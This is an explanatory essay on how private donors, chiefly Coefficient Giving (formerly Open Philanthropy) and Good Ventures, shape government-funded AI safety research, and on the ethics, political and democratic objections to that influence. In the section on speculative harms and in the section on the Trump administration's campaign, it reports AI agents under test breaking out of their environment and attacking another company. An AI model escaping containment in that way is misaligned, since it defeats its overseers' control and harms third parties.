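# Philanthropic influence on government AI safety research through jointly funded programmes

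## Who pays for jointly funded AI safety research, and how a public call is made

In jointly funded AI safety research, a public body runs the programme and private donors or companies pay part of the cost. For example, in February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, offered $20 million over two years for research on making systems that contain machine learning safe. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the public call that set out the terms, named two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and said the programme built on the "joint goals" of all three organisations. Both partners drew on one couple's fortune and had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Critics object that such donors have shaped what governments call AI safety without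 being accountable to voters. Defenders reply that governments lacked both the expertise and the interest to start this research alone.

### The terms in dispute

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. NSF had in mind systems used in hospitals, courts, vehicles and finance, and wanted them to work reliably in conditions their designers had not foreseen. Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with making AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the British-led Alignment Project, defines the aim as systems "that operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". A misaligned system can still be capable, as when a program rewarded for closing customer complaints becomes very good at closing them without solving the customers' problems.

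AI ethics is research on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, most of which are already occurring. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The terms overlap more than the dispute over them suggests. An engineer can work on alignment without believing in existential risk, since a system that ignores its instructions is already a nuisance. A hiring tool that marks down women also does harm, so the people who study it are doing safety research in the ordinary sense of the term. The two sides disagree partly about whether governments should define safety research that broadly.

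### Effective altruism and the Moskovitz–Tuna fortune

Effective altruism (EA) is a loose movement of people who try to work out how money and time can do the most good. An AFP explainer, carried by The Standard in October 2026, traced it to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which compares charities by the good they achieve. The movement's three main causes are global poverty, factory farming and, most controversially, global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent champion of the movement, received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud in 2024. Many in the Trump administration blame EA for exaggerated fears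 about AI.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, chooses causes as different as malaria nets and AI by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how far more money would help. An unlikely catastrophe can score very high on the first test. If a grant cut the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI risk looked like "a low probability, but a really big outcome". But nobody can measure a figure like one in a million. When announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) conceded that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative for catastrophic risks, where its staff rely on strategic priorities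 and qualitative comparison. Its priorities in AI therefore depend much more on staff judgement than its priorities in malaria do.

The money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. In late 2025 Forbes India's *Change agents* put his personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, at about $10 billion. Good Ventures has no staff, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy. It holds and pays out the money, while Coefficient, which Tuna chairs and which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, finds and recommends the grants. Coefficient began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017, according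 to GiveWell (2017).

So the two partners on NSF's call were Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the funder it advised. In *The story behind our new name*, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that many outsiders saw Open Philanthropy as synonymous with Good Ventures, "a fair assumption given where we started". It has since become a little less dependent on Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025, which still leaves about four fifths from Good Ventures.

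Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to work on AI risk in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it forecast more than $1 billion for 2026 (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). These sums cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which mostly means training and recruiting people. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the 2025 figure at about $400 million. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had spent "more than $330 million" on the subject up to October 2023. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, though the two counts may not include the same kinds of grant.

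AI is also only one part of the couple's giving. It made up about a third of what Coefficient directed in 2025, and global health has received the largest share over the years. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced a further sum for health that is larger than the three-year AI total. Government programmes receive very little of the AI money. Open Philanthropy recorded a $5 million grant to NSF for the 2023 programme.

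### Which donors have ties to the movement

Critics often describe private money in AI safety as effective altruism (EA) money, and some of it is. A donor can be tied to the movement by funding its organisations, by professing to belong to it, or by having founders and staff who come out of it. Coefficient has the first and third of these ties. Berger told Smith that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure", and Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Whether Coefficient professes to belong is less clear, since Tuna prefers to stress the ideas over the label and Berger said that the label carries "a lot of baggage". The Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker, has the most direct link, since it started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

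Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the Alignment Project's backers, is harder to classify. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of the movement. But Karnofsky works there and is married to Amodei's sister and co-founder Daniela, and Amodei has signed a public pledge to give at least a tenth of his income to effective charities, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in 2026. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.) Moskovitz also invested in the company in 2021. He and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, which she said would dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. Anthropic does not claim to share the movement's beliefs, and these ties of staff and money are weak evidence of what it wants from a government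 programme.

Schmidt Sciences, by contrast, makes AI grants that lean towards useful applications and faster progress. It is funded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy, and its safety programme came to about $10 million in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon, which also back the Alignment Project, have their own commercial reasons for wanting AI systems that behave as intended.

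Concern about the same risk is not enough to establish a tie. Most grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, go to reducing existential risk from AI, but one of the three kinds of evidence would still be needed to show a tie. Funding alone can also be misleading evidence. Coefficient once contributed to a talent mobility fund at Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the Alignment Project's backers, but it would be a stretch to call Renaissance an EA body for that reason. Private donors have also funded work on AI ethics. In 2017 Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $10 million to help launch a fund for research on bias and accountability, according to a July 2026 survey of technology donors in Observer. An objection to private money as such would also apply to that gift.

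### How a public call is made

A call, or solicitation in American usage, is the public document in which an agency invites research proposals and states what is in scope. Officials choose the topic before publishing the call. An outside funder can influence that choice by offering money for one subject and none for another, or earlier, by paying for the studies from which officials learn what is pressing. Open Philanthropy, for instance, recommended $309,441 to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for research on machine learning in safety-critical environments. That grant does not prove a link to any later call, but it is an example of a kind of influence that is not visible in the call itself. The same is true where donors have paid for experts who work inside government.

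Officials then write the scope of the call, defining terms, listing the kinds of work they want and ruling others out. A funder might comment on a draft, make a definition a condition of the gift, or decline to pay until the text suits it. Because reviewers later score proposals against this wording, anyone who influences the definition of safety at this stage has some influence over every score. In 2023 NSF added four criteria for the programme to the two it applies to every proposal, and it returned without review any proposal that did not have a section on each of the four.

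The funders next decide the total budget and the number, size and length of awards. NSF planned about nine awards a year, none above $1.5 million. A donor can enlarge the total, or tie its gift to matching public money, which can give a small sum a large effect. If Open Philanthropy's $5 million was the whole private share, the programme awarded three public dollars for every private one. A call does not show whether that public money would otherwise have funded different computer science. NSF's published safeguards, including a ban on the partners' employees joining proposals, apply only after the call is published, so they do not cover these earlier decisions.

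In merit review, outside experts assess proposals before the agency decides what to fund. At NSF a programme officer, a staff scientist or engineer who manages grants in a field, usually picks three to ten reviewers without conflicts of interest. They judge how far the work could advance knowledge and how far it could benefit society. In 2023 NSF let its funding partners observe the review, but not suggest reviewers or sit on the panel. In a young field, a donor can still affect who is available to review over time, by paying to train many of the researchers. Coefficient first funded the training scheme now called MATS in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, and the scheme's organisers report that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security.

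At NSF, a programme officer recommends awards, a division director approves or declines them, and only a grants officer can commit the money. NSF tries to tell applicants the outcome within six months. A partner given more power than NSF allowed could veto projects or choose from a ranked list. A partner that only reads the proposals could still fund rejected ones itself, adding research without displacing any. Coefficient's own procedure is much shorter, but a typical grant now relies on the judgement of two people, the grantmaker who investigated it and one other who must actively approve it. In 2026, 12 days after the first conversation, its staff approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

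The last stage is reporting. Researchers with multi-year NSF grants file a report each year, a final report within 120 days of the grant's end, and a short public summary, which NSF posts unedited. NSF agreed to share information from the 2023 programme's project reports with its partners. A funder might ask for extra measures of success, or use the reports to decide whether to pay for another round. Researchers hoping for that round would then have a reason to please both funders.

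The dispute centres on two programmes, one American and one British. One family's fortune supplied the private money for the American programme, whose first awards totalled $10.9 million, according to NSF. The British programme has many more backers.

| Programme | Public bodies | Private and non-profit partners | Sum | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | NSF | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | $20 million planned | Call February 2023; deadlines May 2023 and January 2024 |
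| Alignment Project (UK-led) | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | Over £27 million, public and private together | Launched 2025 |

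## The objection that donors imposed their own idea of AI safety

Two groups that agree on little else accuse these donors of imposing their own idea of AI safety. Researchers in AI ethics and in the social study of science say that the donors have shifted attention and money from the harms AI systems already cause to speculative catastrophes. Members of the Trump administration and their allies say that the donors are alarmists who use talk of safety to restrict a technology the United States needs. The academics have examined research itself much more closely, so their case is more relevant to what a government programme funds.

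### How a small community built a field

In April 2024 Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the online journal *First Monday*. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority) have merged into a single community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the idea for the paper came in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was putting his cryptocurrency fortune into a new philanthropy. She had long noticed this close-knit community, which was outside the mainstream, at academic and industry events,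 and wanted to know what a large sum of money would do for it.

The study is qualitative. According to the abstract for a talk by Ahmed, posted by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, it covers online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Community-building happens through web forums and career advice. The co-authors illustrate it with an imaginary student who joins a campus society, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that surpass people, takes a job building language models, and keeps reading the safety papers that forum members post. Forecasters estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Research papers turn the community's moral concern into technical problems, and prizes pay people to work on them.

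In 2022 Bankman-Fried's grantmaker, the Future Fund, offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved its forecasts past a set threshold. The Fund estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would "go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential" after losing control of it. An argument that brought the figure down to 7% or up to 35% would win. Entrants could publish anywhere, but the announcement pointed them first to three forums that the community uses. The Fund chose the question, but it paid the same for a lower estimate as for a higher one, so the prize did not reward agreement. Open Philanthropy held its own essay contest on AI in 2023 and ranked highly an entry based on the observation that financial markets did not expect AGI for decades.

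All four mechanisms operate before an agency writes a call. When officials want advice on AI safety, the people most ready to give it may have come up through the same forums and career schemes, and the best-known papers may use the community's terms. Ahmed and her co-authors argue that members of the community now work in enough companies, universities and policy organisations to keep influencing the debate. Ahmed also told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of teaching and thought of it as just another grant. A philosopher asked her whether the community had a culture of disclosure, like the one for research that tobacco companies fund. Ahmed said that she and her colleagues had instead seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism.

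The study describes one community closely and deliberately leaves out the AI ethics community, so it offers no comparison. Many fields recruit through mentoring, prizes and meetings. A description of how ideas spread cannot show that any particular funding call would have read differently without those ideas, though studies of what researchers publish might help. The paper also had a friendly review. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal's special issue, told Hendrix that its authors reviewed one another's work. The editors wanted a supportive process because earlier reviewers had discouraged several authors from naming power as a problem. Metcalf also conceded that most work in AI is already grounded and practical, though he thought it lacked the money, attention and coherence of the movement he was criticising.

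### The beliefs behind the wish to build AGI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who leads the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres go further back, to the beliefs that made people want AGI. They call these beliefs TESCREAL. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds.

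In their paper in the special issue, Gebru and Torres trace the thinking behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They argue that its prejudices, including racism and contempt for disabled people, remain widespread among those building AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape accountability. They urge researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols.

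Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety there, told Hendrix that profit alone cannot explain DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and that these companies and the field of AI safety both grew out of the belief that superintelligent machines would bring either utopia or extinction. If that is right, a government that funds research on controlling AGI has partly accepted that somebody should build it.

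Torres also objects to the vocabulary. Torres argues that the movement's literature defines an existential catastrophe as anything that prevents a technological utopia, and includes in "humanity" the enhanced descendants who might replace present-day people. Someone who takes "preventing existential risk" to mean "keeping people alive" may therefore be endorsing something else. The Future Fund's phrase about humanity's "future potential" leaves room for this broader meaning. But the British institute's definition of alignment, which refers to systems that operate according to "our goals", makes no claim about the far future, and an official could adopt it without knowing about transhumanism.

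It is unclear how much the history explains. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative, given how loosely the beliefs are connected. Torres accepts that many people at the AI companies either reject these visions or do not know how close they are to them. A field's origins also cannot settle whether a particular study deserves money. A method for detecting when a program misreports its own work would be useful regardless of who first wanted it. Gebru and Torres's preference for defined tasks is also fairly close to NSF's 2023 call, which was aimed at particular uses.

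### Speculative harms and present ones

A simpler complaint, which doesn't depend on the history, is that policymakers have limited time and money, and whatever they spend on catastrophes that may never come they cannot spend on harms that are already here. Ahmed gave Hendrix the example of rules against AI-assisted bioweapons. She said that instructions for making such weapons have been online since the early internet, and that if no attack ever came, officials would have worked to prevent something that might never have happened anyway, while putting off problems whose proposed solutions they could test. An article in Scientific American listed some of those problems, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and routine discrimination in housing and health care. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who works on audits of AI systems, has also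 complained about the attention that speculative harms receive.

Myers West and Kak, in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, made this complaint about the public debate of 2023, when AI executives warned of extinction and Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* extends it to the British taskforce that later became AISI, whose mandate it describes as centred on "extreme, hypothetical risks". Anyone can check this claim against the research that AISI invites.

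The philosopher Seth Lazar accepts part of the complaint. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he grants that anyone who studies the effects of future AI has to agree, at least in part, with the companies that profit most when people believe in its power. He still defends such work within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures people can reliably picture by projecting from present technology and institutions.

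At least one harm that was speculative in 2024 has occurred since most of these critics wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked another company. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, dates the Trump administration's quarrel with effective altruism from this event. Research on keeping agents within their limits now addresses a harm that has happened. The critics' point still holds for AI-assisted bioweapons, which nobody has yet built, and more so for machines that replace the human species.

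### What the wide and narrow meanings include

Whether anyone has narrowed AI safety depends on how broad the field should be. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish several meanings of the term. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

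Critics blame donors for narrowing AI safety to the prevention of catastrophe, which sidelines research on bias, toxic output, misinformation, privacy, and economic and environmental harm, along with technical work on the short-term harms of systems that will soon exist. Even the broader Safety Conception, which covers work to prevent harm from AI, excludes part of AI ethics. Someone who asks whether a company may legitimately hold power over people through its software, or what justice requires for those an algorithm has already harmed, may not be trying to prevent harm. A funder that fully adopted the Safety Conception would therefore still leave some critics dissatisfied.

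| Kind of research | Any harm from AI | Mainly future catastrophe | Engineering methods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in decisions about people | Included | Left out | Included if it uses those methods |
| How well a present system withstands inputs designed to mislead it | Included | Included if linked to future catastrophe | Included |
| Theory about whether advanced systems would seek power | Included | Included | Left out |
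| Licensing rules for very large models | Included | Included if aimed at catastrophe | Left out |
| Whether power exercised through AI is legitimate | Left out | Left out | Left out |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the narrow meaning of "AI safety" in how the field describes itself. The first reason the AI Alignment Forum gives for its existence is that powerful misaligned AI may pose the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Their examples come mostly from researchers and the organisations they work in. The one American government body they quote, the former US AI Safety Institute, referred to understanding and mitigating the risks of "advanced AI", which they count as closer to the wide meaning. Their examples are good evidence that insiders often use the term narrowly, but much weaker evidence that governments have copied them.

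They prefer the wide meaning for two reasons. First, ordinary and catastrophic harms often share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text its makers trained it on. Second, the narrow meaning encourages gatekeeping. If two teams ran similar experiments on present systems, only the team that presented its results as lessons about future systems would be doing "safety" research. Researchers who already believe in the catastrophe are the most likely to frame their work that way. A funding call could have the same effect without mentioning extinction if it required applicants to explain how their results would carry over to far more capable machines.

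People who fear catastrophe might reply that the broad definition of AI safety would leave the most important work underfunded. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would have to compete on how much harm it prevents. They suspect that it would not prevent more harm than other work, but they offer no estimate, and there is no agreed scale for comparing a study of biased lending with one of deceptive agents. It is easier to apply their advice that funders be open to proposals that do not claim to reduce catastrophic or existential risk.

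### The campaign against "doomers"

The Trump administration objects that the donors have made governments and the public too cautious. Its quarrel with effective altruism escalated in September 2026. According to Singer, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, saying that the company's researchers believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later, Dario Amodei called for slower development. Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

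David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser who was formerly the administration's AI czar, argues that organisations with links to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation and could handicap the United States against its competitors (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). His argument is strongest if one accepts that AI will decide which country leads the world and that China will not slow down, because rules based on an unproven fear would then do large and certain harm. His charge concerns regulation, and to extend it to research he would have to show that public money for alignment also slows American companies down. That is much harder to argue when those companies want systems that follow instructions.

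Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, made a more principled version of the objection. In posts on X, which ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) quoted in Spanish, he compared effective altruism to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote that both claim special knowledge, the old revolutionary vanguard about where history was heading and the new one about humanity's probabilities, and that both conclude an enlightened few must restrict everyone else for their own good. Here too the objection is to restriction, but the same reasoning would apply to a public funding call whose scope depended on a donor's private estimate of the odds of extinction.

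The memo of September 2026 makes a cruder case. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a Trump political adviser, whom they did not name, wrote it. The adviser does not work for the White House, though the memo circulated there. In November, an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), called it "a White House memo", but Curi and Caputo's account is more specific and they had the text. The memo is therefore evidence of what Trump's allies wanted him to hear, and should not be read as a statement of government policy.

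The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that the movement puts foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families. A passage headed "The Anthropic knot" sets out Amodei's family ties to Karnofsky. The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying any of them directly to Amodei. Almost all of this is about association. Even if every family tie is real, it would not show who drafted a research call or what the call left out.

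The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, has tried to document the network in more detail. Its article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* concerns an open letter of July 2026, in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. The Review links Encode to the network through donors such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Guidelight through its leaders' past jobs and political donations. One of those leaders, Page Hedley, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015. The grants are evidence of a tie, but a forum account and similar political donations are weak evidence of coordination.

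The Review's investigation discusses research only once, when it treats an August report by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, as technical support for the slowdown campaign. The report investigated a single incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents, and did not come from a public call. The two companies involved had already disclosed the attack in July, so the safety organisations did not create the event that alarmed people.

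### Concern beyond effective altruism

Defenders of the donors point out that fear of AI extends far beyond the effective altruism movement. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In this account, attacking the movement is a way to discredit a much broader fear before it leads to legislation. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (thezvi) reports a similar result from the American pollster David Shor, who found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Voters nevertheless ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues. Both polls also followed a summer of alarming news and are weak evidence of what the public wanted in 2023, when NSF published its call.

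The idea is also much older than the movement. Singer notes that Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that intelligent machines might threaten their makers, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the same danger in 1960. Curi and Caputo reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have joined Amodei in calling for slower development. Altman and Musk are very unlikely to be speaking for Coefficient Giving, although Altman's company once took its money and Musk once had contacts with the movement's philosophers.

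Yet some of the movement's admirers give it more credit than this reply does. At a conference in New York in October 2026, the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes praised its work on AI safety. "Without those pioneers... nobody would still today take this issue very seriously," he told AFP, according to Khaleej Times. If he is right, the donors did much to make an old worry respectable, and today's broad concern doesn't show that they had no influence, though it is evidence against the charge that only a sect believes in the risk. Politico's 2023 reporting on donor-backed fellows in Congress concerns a more direct route by which the same ideas could have reached officials.

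### Whom the donors serve

The two groups of critics give incompatible accounts of whose interests AI safety serves. Gebru and Torres argue that the language of safety protects the companies racing to build AGI, while Sacks considers the organisations behind it a threat to the American AI industry. Trump went further in a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), predicting that the people who warn about AI would turn out to be working for others who do not have the country's interests in mind. The critics' fears about policy also conflict, since Ahmed fears that the urgency of AI safety will produce policies that change nothing, whereas Sacks fears rules strict enough to cost the United States its lead.

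Torres partly reconciles these views. Torres told Hendrix that even the gloomiest members of the movement want AGI eventually and think only that the world is not ready for it, and that some of them helped get the leading companies founded and funded. Scribner noted that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Donors could have helped start the race and later tried to slow it down, in which case each group would be describing a different period. But that still would not show what the donors wanted from a research programme, since people who hope for AGI and people who dread it both have reasons to pay for work on control.

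Sankar and Torres make nearly the same objection, that a small, unelected group is deciding for the rest. Sankar criticises an enlightened few for restricting other people for their own good. Torres calls the movement's vision of the future "a kind of tyranny", devised almost entirely by white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley and imposed on everyone else. The objection would stand whether the donors were speeding AI up or slowing it down, and even if they were right about the danger.

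## The objection that private donors should not set public priorities

Sankar and Torres disagree about AI, yet both object that a small, unelected group is deciding for everyone else. Political philosophers have developed that objection in detail, mostly by looking at schools, libraries and poverty relief. Even if advanced AI systems do threaten everyone, and Coefficient Giving has picked the best research for preventing the harm and gains nothing by doing so, a critic can still ask why one wealthy couple should have more say than other citizens over what a public agency studies. The political philosopher Theodore Lechterman, whom Capital Research Center quotes in a profile of his book *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021), writes that philanthropy with "good intentions, careful strategy, and impressive results" can still corrode democracy.

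### What the philosophers assume

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that democracy requires both fair elections and an equal opportunity for citizens to influence politics. He regards large-scale giving as a form of power, because the giver directs private wealth towards a public purpose, and he argues that large foundations escape the usual checks on power. A company that sells bad goods loses customers and a politician who makes bad decisions can lose office, but a foundation, as Reich wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review, has nothing to sell and nobody in it stands for election. The people best placed to notice its errors are often its grantees, who want further grants. In an earlier essay for Boston Review, Reich quoted the judge Richard Posner, who called a perpetual charitable foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable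 to nobody".

Reich adds that the public pays for part of this power. When an American in the 39% tax bracket of 2017 gave $1,000 to a food bank and deducted it, the donor bore $610 of the cost and the Treasury lost the other $390. Subsidies of this kind cost more than $50 billion in 2016. Reich's point is a reply to donors who say that they are only spending their own money. He repeats a story in which George Soros allegedly announced "This is my money" at a meeting at his foundation, and a junior employee pointed out that about half of it would otherwise be in the Treasury. The objection does not depend on the tax subsidy, however, because Reich holds that the very rich would have enormous power even with no tax advantage. Critics of a gift to a research agency therefore do not need to work out what tax relief the donor received. Reich does not want to abolish foundations, which he thinks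 can justify themselves by paying for long, risky experiments.

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, believes that people in a democracy should relate to one another as equals. In *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018), she argued that the influence of the rich can be undemocratic even when their motives are public-spirited or their money bypasses government. She developed the argument in her book *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). In a podcast interview about the book, Examining Ethics' *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she gave the example of the Gates Foundation, which offered money to American states applying for federal education grants if they could show that their plans matched the foundation's priorities. She compared this with a campaign donor who gives in the expectation that officials will adopt the donor's views. Perhaps nobody in the Gates case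 was selfish, and the officials presumably wanted more money for schools, but the preferences of rich people still helped set the states' priorities.

Saunders-Hastings also worries about paternalism, which she defines as trying to influence people for their own good in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. She argues that a gift can be paternalistic even though it forces no one, because recipients may come to defer to the giver over time. This charge fits the AI donors awkwardly, because an agency has no welfare of its own to protect, and a donor who thinks that officials understand little about AI may be correct. In a 2023 exchange that paired his review of her book with her review of his, *The Tyranny of Generosity*, Lechterman suggested separating paternalism from other objectionable kinds of power, including technocracy, or rule by experts, which is closer to what critics of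 the AI donors fear.

Lechterman (2022), in *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, argues that philanthropy can put public decisions into private hands and turn unequal wealth into unequal political power. His main principle, democratic sovereignty, is that major social outcomes are fully legitimate only if citizens collectively authorised the decisions that produced them. He applies it strictly to the goods on which free and equal citizenship depends, such as basic education, poverty relief and police protection. He is much less strict about art, sport and other goods whose value citizens reasonably dispute, because donors can provide what a majority would not vote for.

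This distinction is awkward for the donors, because the more seriously one takes their warnings, the stronger Lechterman's case for public control becomes. Private money adds welcome variety if AI safety is one scholarly interest among many. But if AI could kill everyone, protection from it is much more like policing than like art, and citizens have a very strong claim to control that protection. Lechterman does accept private help in emergencies, provided that it is temporary and helps government to take over the work. On his view, a donor could properly help to start a public programme on AI safety but should not expect to stay for decades.

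Saunders-Hastings pointed out that the principle assumes public institutions respond to citizens better than donors do, and asked how democratic a government must be before it can claim a monopoly. Lechterman replied that donors who do a government's work take on some of its democratic duties, such as letting the people affected take part in decisions and oversee them.

### Influence, accountability and openness

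These arguments contain three different complaints. The first is that a donor has more influence than other citizens over a decision that belongs to all of them. The second is that a donor who turns out to be wrong does not have to answer to the people harmed by the mistake. The third is that outsiders cannot find out how the donor and the agency reached their decision.

The objection combines three complaints, that donors have unequal influence, that they act in private, and that voters cannot remove them. Each can be true without the others. A donor who published every email to an agency would still have more influence than an ordinary voter. A minister might settle a research budget in private, but voters can remove the minister's party at the next election. A panel of citizens chosen by lot could publish its minutes and give its members equal votes, yet nobody could vote them out for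 a bad choice.

The complaint about lack of openness is weaker against the AI donors than against foundations in general. American foundations must spend 5% of their assets a year and file a tax form with basic data, but they need not publish a strategy, an evaluation or the reasons for any decision. Reich said in Stanford News' *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy* that more than 90% of them have no website. Coefficient Giving publishes much more, and NSF named both partners in its call. But grant records and calls need not show who suggested the topic or what a partner said about the draft, and a charge of undue influence depends on those facts.

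### An illustration: a matched gift of $10 million

In a hypothetical case, a public research agency has $10 million in uncommitted funds. Under their usual procedures, its officials would spend all of it on making hospital software more reliable. A donor who worries about advanced AI offers $10 million for research on whether AI agents obey an order to stop, on condition that the agency spends $10 million of its own on the same topic, and the agency agrees.

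The public body now spends $20 million on research into stopping AI agents and nothing on hospital software. Its staff and reviewers still choose which researchers receive funding, but the donor has chosen the topic for the full amount, half of which is public money. This would be agenda capture, which means that an outside party's priorities have replaced those that a public body would have set through its own procedures.

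If the agency had already decided to spend its $10 million on stopping agents, however, the condition does not change how the agency spends its money, and the donor has chosen the topic only for the donor's own money. In general, the amount of public money the gift redirects is $10 million minus whatever the agency would have spent on the topic anyway.

| What happens | Research on stopping agents | Hospital software | Public money redirected |
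|---|---|---|---|
| Agency accepts, having planned nothing on the topic | $20 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Agency accepts, having planned $4 million on the topic | $20 million | $0 | $6 million |
| Agency accepts, having planned $10 million on the topic | $20 million | $0 | $0 |
| Agency refuses, having planned nothing on the topic | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
| Donor gives $10 million with no conditions, and the agency keeps its own priority | $0 | $20 million | $0 |

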